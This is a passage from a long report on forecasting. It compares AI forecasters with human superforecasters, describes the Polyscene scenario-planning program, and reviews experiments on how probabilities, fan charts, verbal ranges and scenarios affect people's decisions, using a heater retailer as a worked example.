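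The Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season, shows the same trend. Alexander reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI forecaster from Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup by late August. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, but his change of mind fits the tournament scores.

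### Objections to the claim of parity

The fullest criticism of the July result comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from 2024. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, though teams consistently beat individuals in earlier research. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that ForecastBench averaged about eight superforecasters per question, while the company's own projects normally use at least 16.

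The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that a new round with the old design would go out of date in the same way. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because their human forecasters make current forecasts, work together and answer the same questions as the AI systems. Good Judgment had praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date, and noted in July that the professionals were winning there by a large margin, but the 2026 results have since made that remark out of date.

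Another problem is that the difficulty adjustment makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Good Judgment quoted a superforecaster score of 80.3 on market questions in April 2026. By August the score had fallen to 75.6, although no superforecaster had changed a forecast. Dominus traced the drop to the last step of the calculation, which adds the market's average error back in before converting to the index. The pool of questions had become harder for the market, so everyone's index fell.

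This matters to anyone who quotes an index from an old article, but it does not undermine the ranking on a given day. The institute tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew the true ranking. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually favourable mix of questions in 2024. Correcting for the mix barely changed their score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

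Copying is the more serious worry. A system that sees the market price can repeat it, and the institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did almost exactly that. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions. A system that only repeats prices would not help a retailer who asks about something no market covers.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeated the price in the prompt on every market question would have had an index of 70.9 in August 2026. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price in the prompt. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6, so the leading AI forecaster seems to add about as much to the market price as the superforecasters do. A forecaster who somehow copied the more accurate price from the deadline itself would have reached only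 72.3.

Neither the superforecasters' lead over the market nor Cassi AI's is statistically secure. With 527 entries, a few will beat the market by luck, and no entry passes a test that allows for this. Dominus argues that a simpler test is fair for these two, because other people had already singled them out. The argument works for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi AI, which the institute singled out because of its high score on much the same questions.

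Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better or worse than the market and relied heavily on market prices in its written reasoning. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fluctuated below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but their advantage on this one event was very small. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% lowers the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.0064 if the event happens, while a single miss at 100% would add a full point.

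Together, the ForecastBench and Metaculus results are good evidence that the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on short-range questions about public events. The two sources have different weaknesses, so the same flaw is unlikely to explain both results.

### Where accuracy is lower or unknown

ForecastBench includes questions with horizons from a week to ten years, but most of the questions that have resolved had short horizons. The spring 2026 Metaculus questions all resolved between January and May 2026. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts for 2040 are, such as one AI forecaster's 7% probability that the rate of colds will halve.

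Both human and AI forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, that year, and AI did solve one. One surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander points to a long list of other forecasts that were too low, while noting that some experts see no special problem. The progress of AI forecasters is a small example. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend on ForecastBench and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027. The institute announced that AI had done so in July 2026, ten months ahead of that estimate but within its 95% interval of April 2026 to May 2028.

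The retailer needs a forecast of a quantity, and there is little evidence on how well AI systems produce these. ForecastBench has only yes/no questions, though the institute planned to add questions in autumn 2026 about quantiles, which the order-quantity rule requires. The spring Metaculus tournament had 27 numeric questions, and the AI team beat the professionals on these by an average of 3.47 points while losing slightly on the other types. Metaculus warns against putting much weight on such small samples. It also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so AI forecasters are not penalized for their worst mistakes.

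AI systems also did markedly worse on conditional forecasts when the institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. The institute is preparing a new test.

The retailer will probably use an ordinary chat assistant rather than one of the systems at the top of these leaderboards. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised forecasters and would match top humans by the end of the year. Metaculus roughly measures the difference by entering dozens of its own AI forecasters, which use different models with the same short prompt and, usually, news from a search service. One of these simple forecasters won the tournament in early 2025 and another came second in the next quarter. In spring 2026 the best one, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173, by which time builders of specialised systems had learned to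 get more out of the models.

Forecasts also depend on how much the model reasons before answering. Metaculus ran eight pairs of its forecasters that differed only in this setting, and the version that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. Access to information matters even more. ForecastBench runs a group of plain models without the tools that tournament entries have, once with the market price and once without it. Dominus calculates that their typical index on market questions is 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. An assistant that cannot look anything up may have almost nothing to contribute on a question about current events, however confident its answer sounds.

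Benchmarks also supply the precise question that a retailer would have to write. Good Judgment reports that in its trials, leading models assumed that nonexistent data was available and wrote questions that could resolve in more than one way. If the retailer lets the assistant turn "how many heaters?" into a forecasting question, the assistant might choose national heater sales, which are easy to look up but of little help to one shop.

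### How AI systems build scenario sets

AI systems can also produce scenarios. Those written by chat assistants usually read well, but Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) note in *Polyscene* that stories from language models are often inconsistent and that invented facts make them less credible. This criticism may soon be outdated as models improve.

Older software built scenarios in other ways. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor generated many chains of events, scored each by its estimated likelihood, and grouped similar ones into scenarios. Other programs search for combinations of conditions that can all be true at once, but they return only the end state, not the events that lead to it.

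Polyscene is a planner, a program that searches for sequences of events under explicit rules. An analyst has to write the rules first. They list the facts that can change, the events that can change them, and the conditions under which each event can happen. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's exercise from 1972. Their model has five possible events:

- War breaks out between Israel and Egypt.
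- The United States resupplies Israel.
- The oil cartel imposes an embargo, which it does only after the resupply.
- The cartel splits.
- The American economy grows, which requires a split cartel.

The analyst then adds what each actor wants, what the organisation is concerned about, and what it expects to happen. Here, Shell is concerned about America's ability to buy oil and expects a united cartel in a peaceful region. The analyst also picks the drivers, the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another. The drivers in this example are whether the cartel stays united and whether there is war. The last input is a budget, the maximum number of events allowed in a story.

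Polyscene searches for every story within the budget that meets four conditions:

1. **Internal consistency.** Some rules must hold at every moment. An embargo needs a united cartel, so the program rejects a story in which the cartel imposes one and then splits while it is still in force.
2. **Relevance.** Something the organisation cares about must end up different. A war followed by a resupply, with no embargo, leaves America as able to buy oil as before, so it is out.
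3. **Challenge.** The drivers must not end as the organisation expected.
4. **Plausibility.** Each actor's move must serve its own aims, answer a move against it, or set up a later move that does. Moves must also connect to the rest of the story and not go round in circles. A chance event such as the outbreak of war must lead to somebody's action.

A fifth condition, differentiation, applies to the set of scenarios. The program returns one story for each combination of final driver values it can reach, so stories that reach the same values by different routes count as one. With a limit of three events, the Shell model gives two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows. Allowing a fourth event adds a third scenario, in which war breaks out and the cartel splits.

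Abdelwahed and colleagues applied the method to conflicts among six countries. They took the countries' relationships on 1 January 2021 from a database of news events and allowed five events per story. The six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars, and the program reached eight of them. Between them, the eight scenarios put five of the pairs at war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each is the ending of one of the scenarios.

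Someone picking five of the 15 pairs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. But the researchers wrote their model's rules after the wars, and hindsight may have influenced which events and motives they included. A test with rules written today and checked in 2031 would be much stronger.

Their second study examined how a closed or diverted shipping route would affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. The scenarios for the Suez Canal, again starting from January 2021, included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. They did not include the production stops of January 2024, which would have affected a manufacturer most directly.

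### Comparing AI sets with human ones

In 1972, Shell's planners considered two families of futures, one with an oil supply disruption and one without, and Polyscene's two scenarios roughly match them. The match is weak evidence of Polyscene's skill, because Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the actors and events with the 1973 embargo in mind. Shell's scenarios focused more on oil supply and producing countries' revenues than on war.

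Polyscene's clearest advantage over people is that it can explore thousands of combinations of drivers and start again the next day with new data. A typical workshop combines the two most uncertain drivers into four themes, writes three to five stories, and cannot easily repeat the exercise when conditions change. Polyscene also does not favor familiar futures, whereas groups of experts tend to return to them.

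What the program can find still depends on what people put into it. If the analyst had left out the cartel's wish for an embargo, the plausibility rule would have rejected the disruption story, the one closest to what happened. A workshop can overlook the same motive, but someone in the room may object. Harford also values the exercise itself because it brings experts and decision makers together to think in a structured way. A manager who receives a finished set of scenarios from a machine misses that benefit.

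For the heaters, an analyst might choose two drivers: whether a long freeze sets in and whether the rival chain closes. The retailer expects one of the four combinations, no freeze and an open rival, so Polyscene would return up to three scenarios, including one with a freeze and the rival closed. Unlike the three original winters, this set includes a cause of high demand other than the weather.

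It would also give the bankruptcy the same standing as the freeze, since the method by design does not rank scenarios by likelihood. That can do harm if the retailer applies the regret rule, because a single unlikely scenario can change the rule's result. This will happen more often when a program searches more thoroughly for extreme futures.

### Why scenario sets have no agreed score

A program can check some qualities of a scenario set. It can measure differentiation by counting distinct outcomes, and check internal consistency by testing each scenario against a list of rules. These checks are useful, but a set can pass them all and still leave out the future that matters, for example when its scenarios differ only on unimportant drivers.

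Plausibility is harder to judge. Scenario planners call a story plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. Experts who rate stories for plausibility may mark down those that contradict their expectations, which are the stories the challenge criterion is meant to bring in.

One could check whether the set contained what actually happened, as Abdelwahed and colleagues did with the wars. This test favours larger sets. A set with all 32,768 combinations of wars would be certain to contain the right one, but no official could use it. The Brier score penalises this kind of hedging, because a forecaster who always says 50% scores worse than anyone who knows more, but a scenario without a probability gets no penalty when it fails to come true.

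A good set of scenarios may prove inaccurate because people act on it. Pérez-Ortiz argues that the purpose of foresight is to help people identify actions that lead to a better future. If officials read a scenario about a water shortage and build a reservoir in time to prevent it, a score that checks scenarios against events would count their most useful scenario as a miss.

If the coming winter is normal, the assistant's 20% forecast of a cold winter has a squared error of 0.04. After thirty winters, the retailer will know fairly well whether to trust such forecasts. One of the assistant's descriptions of a mild, a normal and a cold winter will be close to the truth every year. But the same would be true of almost any other three descriptions that ranged from warm to cold, so the retailer could not tell from the record which set was better.

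## Do probabilities and ranges lead to better decisions than single numbers?

Calibrated probabilities are provably never worse, on average, than a single number if people understand them and act on them sensibly. Many forecasters doubt that they do. Researchers have been testing this since at least 1980, mostly with weather forecasts, because a laboratory can simulate a whole winter and pay people according to how well they cope with it.

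### What the weather studies found

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, collected 327 studies of how probability information affects people's decisions to protect themselves. The US National Weather Service supported the work, and the team adds new studies as they appear. Nearly all the studies that compared probabilities with a single predicted outcome found that people given probabilities made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better.

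The figure of 327 makes this finding look better supported than it is. The review cites 15 studies for it, and Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, is an author of at least eight.

The Met Office came to the same conclusion in 2026, when it published a summary of 25 years of research. Ken Mylne, who wrote it, said that forecasters had been wrong to assume that people cannot understand probabilities. An earlier review, Mylne (2023), in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, drew heavily on the American review, so the two institutions are partly relying on the same studies. The Met Office also has a practical interest in the answer, because it is moving to forecasts that run the weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which naturally produce probabilities.

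### A winter of salting roads

An experiment from Joslyn's laboratory shows where the advantage comes from and what its limits are. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked 304 students to manage a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast, rated how much they trusted it, and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. They then saw the actual temperature. Students who finished with more money than they would have had by salting every night received $1 in cash for every $1,000 of the difference.

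Under the cost–loss rule, a student should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%, the first whole percentage above 1,000/6,000.

LeClerc divided the students into four groups. All of them saw the expected temperature, such as 35°F. One group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and another saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A third group saw a recommendation to salt or not, from a computer system that applied the 17% rule without explaining it. LeClerc scored every choice by its expected cost, so that lucky weather would not help anyone:

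| Forecast | Average loss per night compared with the best choices | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.82 |

The percentage removed about a third of the avoidable loss. Neither the difference between percentages and frequencies nor the gain from the recommendation was statistically significant.

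On half of the nights the forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F, and on the other half by 6.5°F. The less accurate forecasts should have made the students salt more, because freezing becomes more likely when the true temperature can be further from the forecast. On comparable nights when salting was the right choice, students who saw no probabilities salted 63% of the time with the better forecasts and 58% with the worse ones, while students who saw probabilities went from 64% to 72%. Trust fell in every group when the forecasts got worse. Students with probabilities trusted the forecasts more throughout, but their trust did not fall significantly less.

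These results come from the 150 students who saw the better forecasts first. For the 134 who started with the worse forecasts, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. Stating the odds may do little to improve decisions or trust when an adviser makes large errors at the start.

Probabilities did not help when the chance of freezing was between 17%, the correct cut-off for salting, and 23%. In that range, students who saw probabilities salted less often than those who did not. Students who said they had used a cut-off set it far too high, at about 31% on average if they saw percentages and 27 days in 100 if they saw frequencies. Only two of the 226 students whose strategies LeClerc classified mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

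In the retailer's case, a cold winter has a 20% chance, and ordering 1,800 heaters instead of 1,000 is the better choice when that chance is above 15%. A retailer who acts only on chances above 30% would order 1,000 despite reading the forecast correctly.

### What six kinds of chart convey

Economic forecasters face the same choice of format. After a 2024 review recommended that the Bank of England stop publishing fan charts, *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the alternatives. The participants were 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including central bank staff, financial journalists and doctoral students in economics. Each saw five charts of forecast inflation in invented economies and earned a bonus for answering questions about them correctly.

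There were six formats:

- a point forecast, drawn as a single line
- a fan chart, with shaded bands that cover 70% and 90% of the likely outcomes
- a range that covers 99% of them
- a box-and-whisker plot, whose box covers the middle 50% and whose whiskers cover 99%
- a dot plot, with one dot for each of nine forecasters' best guesses
- a "speedometer", with a needle at the most likely value and a probability for each section of the dial

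The table gives estimates for the public. The last column shows how many people could say how likely inflation was to fall within a given range.

| Format | Ease of understanding, from 1 to 7 | Found the most likely value | Found the probability of a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | not shown |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | not shown |
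| Box-and-whisker plot | 3.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% |

People found the point forecast easiest to understand, but it misled many of them. The chart contains no information about uncertainty. When asked how much uncertainty it showed, half of the public correctly said they could not tell, and the other half thought there was little. When McMahon and colleagues asked how likely inflation was to fall within a range, more than three-quarters of the public gave a specific probability, which they could not have got from the chart. Nearly all the experts recognized that the chart didn't give enough information to answer.

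Dot plots caused similar mistakes, because they show how far forecasters disagree. Nine forecasters can agree closely and all be wrong.

People found the most likely value on the fan chart about as often as with the point forecast, and half of them could also read a probability off the chart, compared with about 80% of the experts. McMahon and colleagues judge the fan chart the best format overall, although the speedometer scored slightly higher on their combined measure of accuracy. Their preference depends on the public's dislike of the speedometer, which experts liked even less relative to the other charts.

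### Beliefs after a forecast goes wrong

In a second experiment, McMahon and colleagues measured how closely people followed a central bank's forecast before and after it missed. They collected about 1,600 sets of answers from the British public, two from each person, in four steps:

1. Participants saw twelve years of inflation and the bank's past forecasts, then made their own forecasts for the next three years.
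2. They saw the bank's new forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, and could revise their own.
3. They learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast, and revised again.
4. They saw the bank's updated forecast and revised once more.

Before seeing the bank's forecast, 65% of participants were within half a percentage point of the best available forecast for the final year. The share rose to 90% when they saw the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after the miss, and recovered only to 84% after the update.

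At first, people who saw a single line stayed slightly closer to the bank's forecast than people who saw the fan chart, by 0.03 percentage points. The fan chart was better after what McMahon and colleagues call "unlucky" errors, which moved inflation away from the path the bank expected. When these errors were large and upward, people who had seen the fan chart were 0.25 points closer to the best forecast. The advantage was limited to bad misses, since the format made no significant difference on average across all errors. It also became insignificant once the bank updated its forecast.

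Participants were badly overconfident throughout. When McMahon and colleagues asked for a range that would "almost certainly" include the true value, between 65% and 75% of people gave one narrower than the range that had covered only the middle half of past outcomes. The payment scheme may partly explain this, because it gave larger rewards for narrower ranges. Fan charts with a 90% band widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle-half range, but the average was still too narrow. Charts with a 70% band had little effect at this stage.

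The experiment measured beliefs but not decisions. Participants were right to stay close to the bank's forecasts because the researchers had designed them to be the best possible. When a real forecaster's method is faulty, people who stick with the forecast after it misses may be making a mistake.

### When a probability answers the wrong question

Probabilities can also make people's expectations worse. *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* (Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, with its design fixed in advance, on 2,934 voters just before the 2022 French presidential election. The experiment used *The Economist*'s forecast of the first round, in which the top two candidates advance to a run-off. Some voters saw no forecast. The others saw each candidate's forecast vote share, their probability of reaching the run-off,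 a verbal version of that probability, or some combination of these. All the voters then estimated the candidates' vote shares.

Voters tended to overestimate the vote shares to begin with. Seeing only the forecast shares lowered their estimates for Emmanuel Macron by nearly 5 percentage points compared with people who saw no forecast, making them more accurate. Estimates rose by a similar amount among voters who saw only the probabilities, and became less accurate. When voters saw both, the two effects cancelled out. The verbal version had little effect.

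The results differed when Barnfield and colleagues asked voters which two candidates would reach the run-off. Voters who saw both the vote shares and the probabilities did significantly better than those who saw no forecast, but voters who saw only one of the two did not.

A candidate with a 95% chance of reaching the run-off may need only a quarter of the vote, but people can easily let the 95% influence their estimate of the vote share. The retailer could make a similar mistake. "A 70% chance that demand reaches 1,000" gives the chance of one event, but the retailer needs a quantity. The retailer may take the forecast as a sign of strong demand and order too much, or read it as "about 1,000", which turns it back into a point forecast. An assistant can avoid this by stating the forecast in the units of the decision.

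### Misread ranges and words

People often misread how likely the different outcomes within a range are. In the Bank of England study, about 40% of members of the public who saw the 99% range did not recognise that outcomes near the central line were more likely than those near the edges. A retailer who hears "between 600 and 1,800 heaters" may likewise treat every number as equally likely and order 1,200, the midpoint. That order earns $74,000 on average, $3,000 less than the best one.

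People make a similar error with forecast periods. Ripberger and colleagues report two studies in which both experts and laypeople, given the chance of an event within a period, thought it was most likely to happen near the end. They also report that people see a narrow range as a sign of better technology and greater certainty, so an adviser can look more competent by giving a narrower range, even if the evidence doesn't justify it.

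Words are even less reliable. People take "a slight chance" of rain to mean about 1–5%, but "a slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%, because they interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Many use "improbable" for things that almost never happen, while experts may use it for a chance of 10–20%. People also combine verbal forecasts badly. Barnfield and colleagues cite a study by Mislavsky and Gaertig whose title sums up the finding: "60% and 60% is 60%, but Likely and Likely is Very Likely". A retailer who hears "likely" from two assistants could become more confident than either assistant is.

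Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting a number next to a probability word, as in "possible (20% to 30% chance)". This helps both readers who are comfortable with numbers and those who are not. People with weak number skills tend to judge a risk by the story around it, such as whether they remember something similar, while people with stronger skills pay more attention to the stated probability. But on politically sensitive subjects such as climate change and gun control, people tend to read probabilities in ways that suit what they already believe, and one study found that people with stronger number skills did this more.

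Many people also misunderstand "a 30% chance of rain", partly because it is unclear whether the 30% refers to part of the area, part of the day, or days like this one. Most people choose the right meaning when it is worded as 30% of the forecaster's simulations predicting rain.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost the adviser trust?

Advisers often leave out uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tests whether that fear is justified, using four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and one on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

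In the first experiment, people read a short text on unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and a third added that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The numerical range did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, but the verbal statement did.

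The table combines the four online experiments and gives each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| How the text stated the uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The small loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since a figure that could be off by 70,000 deserves less trust than an exact one. The loss that advisers fear, shown in the last column, was close to zero when they used numbers.

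On the BBC website, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They considered the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9% did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. A third group saw "an estimated 3.9%" without the range and did not consider the figure significantly less certain. An assistant that only puts "approximately" in front of a number may therefore fail to convey uncertainty to the user.

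Trust also depended on how the uncertainty was written. In one experiment, reporting a change in unemployment of 116,000 with "±99,000" significantly reduced trust in the number, but reporting it with "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not.

These experiments concerned facts about the present and past, which many readers may have assumed to be exact. People already expect forecasts to be uncertain. LeClerc's students most often set their cut-off for salting at 34°F, two degrees above freezing, even though their forecast gave a single temperature. So admitting uncertainty in a forecast probably reduces trust less than admitting it in a statistic. In the weather studies it usually raised trust, and in the Bank of England's experiment it helped people keep following the forecast after a large error. But Ripberger and colleagues cite a study in which general statements that nobody can know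 the future for certain undermined trust.

### Which forms work best

Statisticians such as David Spiegelhalter have often recommended frequencies, such as "20 out of 100", over percentages, but the weather research does not show a consistent advantage for either. Ripberger and colleagues recommend percentages as the default, partly because frequencies can also mislead. In one study, pregnant women saw a risk as higher when it was written as "1 in X" than when the same risk had a larger numerator and denominator. It seems to matter more that the forecast states what the probability refers to, as in "in about 20 of 100 winters like this one, customers will want 1,800 heaters".

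Someone who has to choose a quantity can use a quantile. The retailer needs the 85% quantile, which is the upper edge of a fan chart's 70% band if outcomes are equally likely to fall above and below the band (15% each). But readers need to know this, and only half of the public could read a probability off the fan chart.

A quantile dotplot makes the calculation easier by drawing the distribution as equally likely dots. For the heaters, a chart of twenty dots would have six at 600, ten at 1,000 and four at 1,800. To cover demand 85% of the time, the retailer counts 17 dots from the left and reaches 1,800. The experiments in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, modelled on the road-salting task, used these charts because they convey a distribution effectively.

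For a yes-or-no decision, the most useful addition is probably the threshold for acting, as in "a 20% chance of a cold winter; the extra 800 heaters pay off above 15%". LeClerc's students had accurate probabilities but chose poor thresholds, and the unexplained recommendation, which had the right threshold built in, did not significantly help either. Stating the probability and the threshold together would give each group what it lacked. The threshold depends on the user's costs, so a public forecaster cannot supply it for everyone, but an AI assistant can ask the user about those costs.

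### From weather forecasts to strategic decisions

LeClerc's students made the same choice 120 times, knew what each mistake would cost, and learned the outcome immediately. The probabilities were also reliable, because LeClerc generated the temperatures from them. An executive deciding whether to enter a new market makes the choice once, with uncertain costs, may wait years for the result, and has no long record to check the odds against.

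So the evidence is strong for decisions such as the heater order, where there are records of past winters and the costs are known. It is much weaker where the probabilities come from judgement. An adviser then also has to convey how good the probabilities are, usually with a rating such as "low confidence", a method that *Uncertain About Uncertainty* calls imperfect. Climate services face this problem when they describe regional climates decades ahead. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025) notes that these services use inventive methods but do not often test systematically whether the methods work.

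Executives also differ from students and the general public. In the Bank of England study, experts read every kind of chart better than the public did, and both groups did best with fan charts. That suggests that limited understanding would be less of an obstacle for executives, although the researchers had personally contacted the 75 experts, many of whom work with economic charts. Training does not remove every bias. In one study that Ripberger and colleagues cite, nearly two-thirds of emergency managers avoided risk when the researchers described the options as gains, and fewer did when they described them as losses.

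Decision makers may also respond to uncertainty by waiting, which the road-salting task did not allow. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Shafir, in which students considered a holiday package. Those who did not know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the decision. The holiday was hypothetical, but an executive who receives a wide range can easily delay a decision by asking for another report. A retailer who waits in autumn may find that the supplier has sold out of heaters.

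## Do scenarios improve judgment?

The studies of road salting, inflation charts and elections compared probabilities with single numbers, and none tested scenarios. Advocates of scenarios claim that stories about several futures make managers less sure of any one forecast, draw their attention to neglected dangers, and lead to plans that can survive a surprise. Researchers have rarely tested these claims. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students.

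The evidence has grown since then, and it suggests that scenarios help people choose among long-range options but can make them worse at estimating a quantity, which is the heater retailer's task.

### Scenarios against forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct comparison. Participants recommended a fishery strategy that had to meet several goals under large uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many strategies, but one group's tool presented forecasts and the other's presented scenarios.

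*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a project outline from the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions, describes the design in more detail. Participants had to set catch limits for years ahead, knowing that scientists disagreed about basic facts, such as how many fish the fleet could take each year without depleting the stock. The forecast version gave best-estimate probabilities, and the scenario version gave alternative futures. The researchers planned the model so that only one strategy, an adaptive one, would satisfy the conflicting goals across a wide range of futures. They left that strategy off the initial list of options to see whether scenarios would help people find it.

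People with scenarios and people with forecasts explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attributed this largely to the scenario group paying more attention to the worst futures.

The scenarios seem to have changed how people judged the options more than which options they looked at. Scenario planners often promise more, saying that stories help people invent better options.

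### Is the robust choice the better one?

Robust options were the better choice in the fishery experiment because the researchers had built the model that way. Lempert has long advocated them, and the experiment posed the kind of problem for which he recommends them.

In other problems, focusing on the worst case can be expensive. Cautiously ordering 600 heaters earns $26,000 less on average than ordering 1,800. Ordering 600 would earn the most on average only if the chance of a mild winter were above 85% instead of 30%.

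Worrying about a bad winter helps the retailer when it leads to a new option, such as reserving 800 heaters, but not when the retailer picks the safest existing option and gives up profit.

### A day with several futures

Phadnis and colleagues studied people who make long-range choices for a living, in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. The agencies handpicked participants for their knowledge of the region, typically owners of freight companies, logistics executives and government planners.

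The first two workshops followed the same steps:

1. A few days beforehand, each expert answered a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were.
2. Each expert then received one scenario, assigned at random so that every group had a similar mix of backgrounds. The groups spent the morning discussing what the region would need in their future. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful.
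3. They answered the questionnaire again.
4. After lunch the groups came together, watched videos of all the scenarios, compared their votes, and discussed which investments were useful in most futures.
5. They answered the questionnaire a third time.

Between the first questionnaire and the last, 55% of judgments changed at the first workshop, in a state transport department, and 70% changed at the second, in an ocean port. A judgment counted as changed if the expert switched sides or reported a different level of confidence, such as "very likely" instead of "likely".

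Average confidence hardly changed. At the port it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. At the state department, experts were highly certain of 158 of their 343 judgments at the start and 157 at the end. Many experts' confidence in particular investments rose or fell, but the changes cancelled out.

The agencies wanted every expert's advice, so there was no control group. Some experts would have given different answers a few days later without seeing any scenario, and nobody knows how many. The figures of 55% and 70% therefore probably overstate the scenarios' effect.

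The direction of the changes is more informative, because it tended to follow the group's view of the investment. Of the port judgments that changed during the morning, 47% became more favourable to the investment. The share was 63% when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario and 31% when the group had found it wasteful. The same experts cast the votes and filled in the questionnaires, so part of this link may reflect people agreeing with their colleagues or staying consistent with their own votes. Still, it suggests that an adviser who describes only one future will tilt the listener toward choices that suit that future.

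Scenarios had the least effect on people who were already certain. At the port, experts changed 37% of the judgments they had started out certain of, compared with 71% of all judgments. That is awkward for a method meant to unsettle confident managers, although Phadnis and colleagues note that an expert who already favours an investment with complete certainty cannot become more favourable to it.

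In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose investment strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. The experts could see on the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, and they had spent the afternoon discussing which investments would work well across different futures, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected. The workshop had no comparison group, but the shift resembles the one in the fishery experiment, which did.

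### Two stories and a worse forecast

Scenarios did harm when the task was to estimate a quantity. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students a problem much like the retailer's. Each student saw charts of the past twenty weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. The researchers had generated the figures so that demand for every product varied randomly around an average of 125 units a week, with no trend.

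For each product, the students forecast the next week's demand, stated how likely demand was to fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. The factory could make 750 units in total. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other. For one phone, the optimistic story praised its design, price and promotion, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

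| What the students saw | Average forecast error | Average chance that production covers demand | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 units | 44.9% | 665 units |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 units | 42.2% | 628 units |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 units | 42.6% | 643 units |

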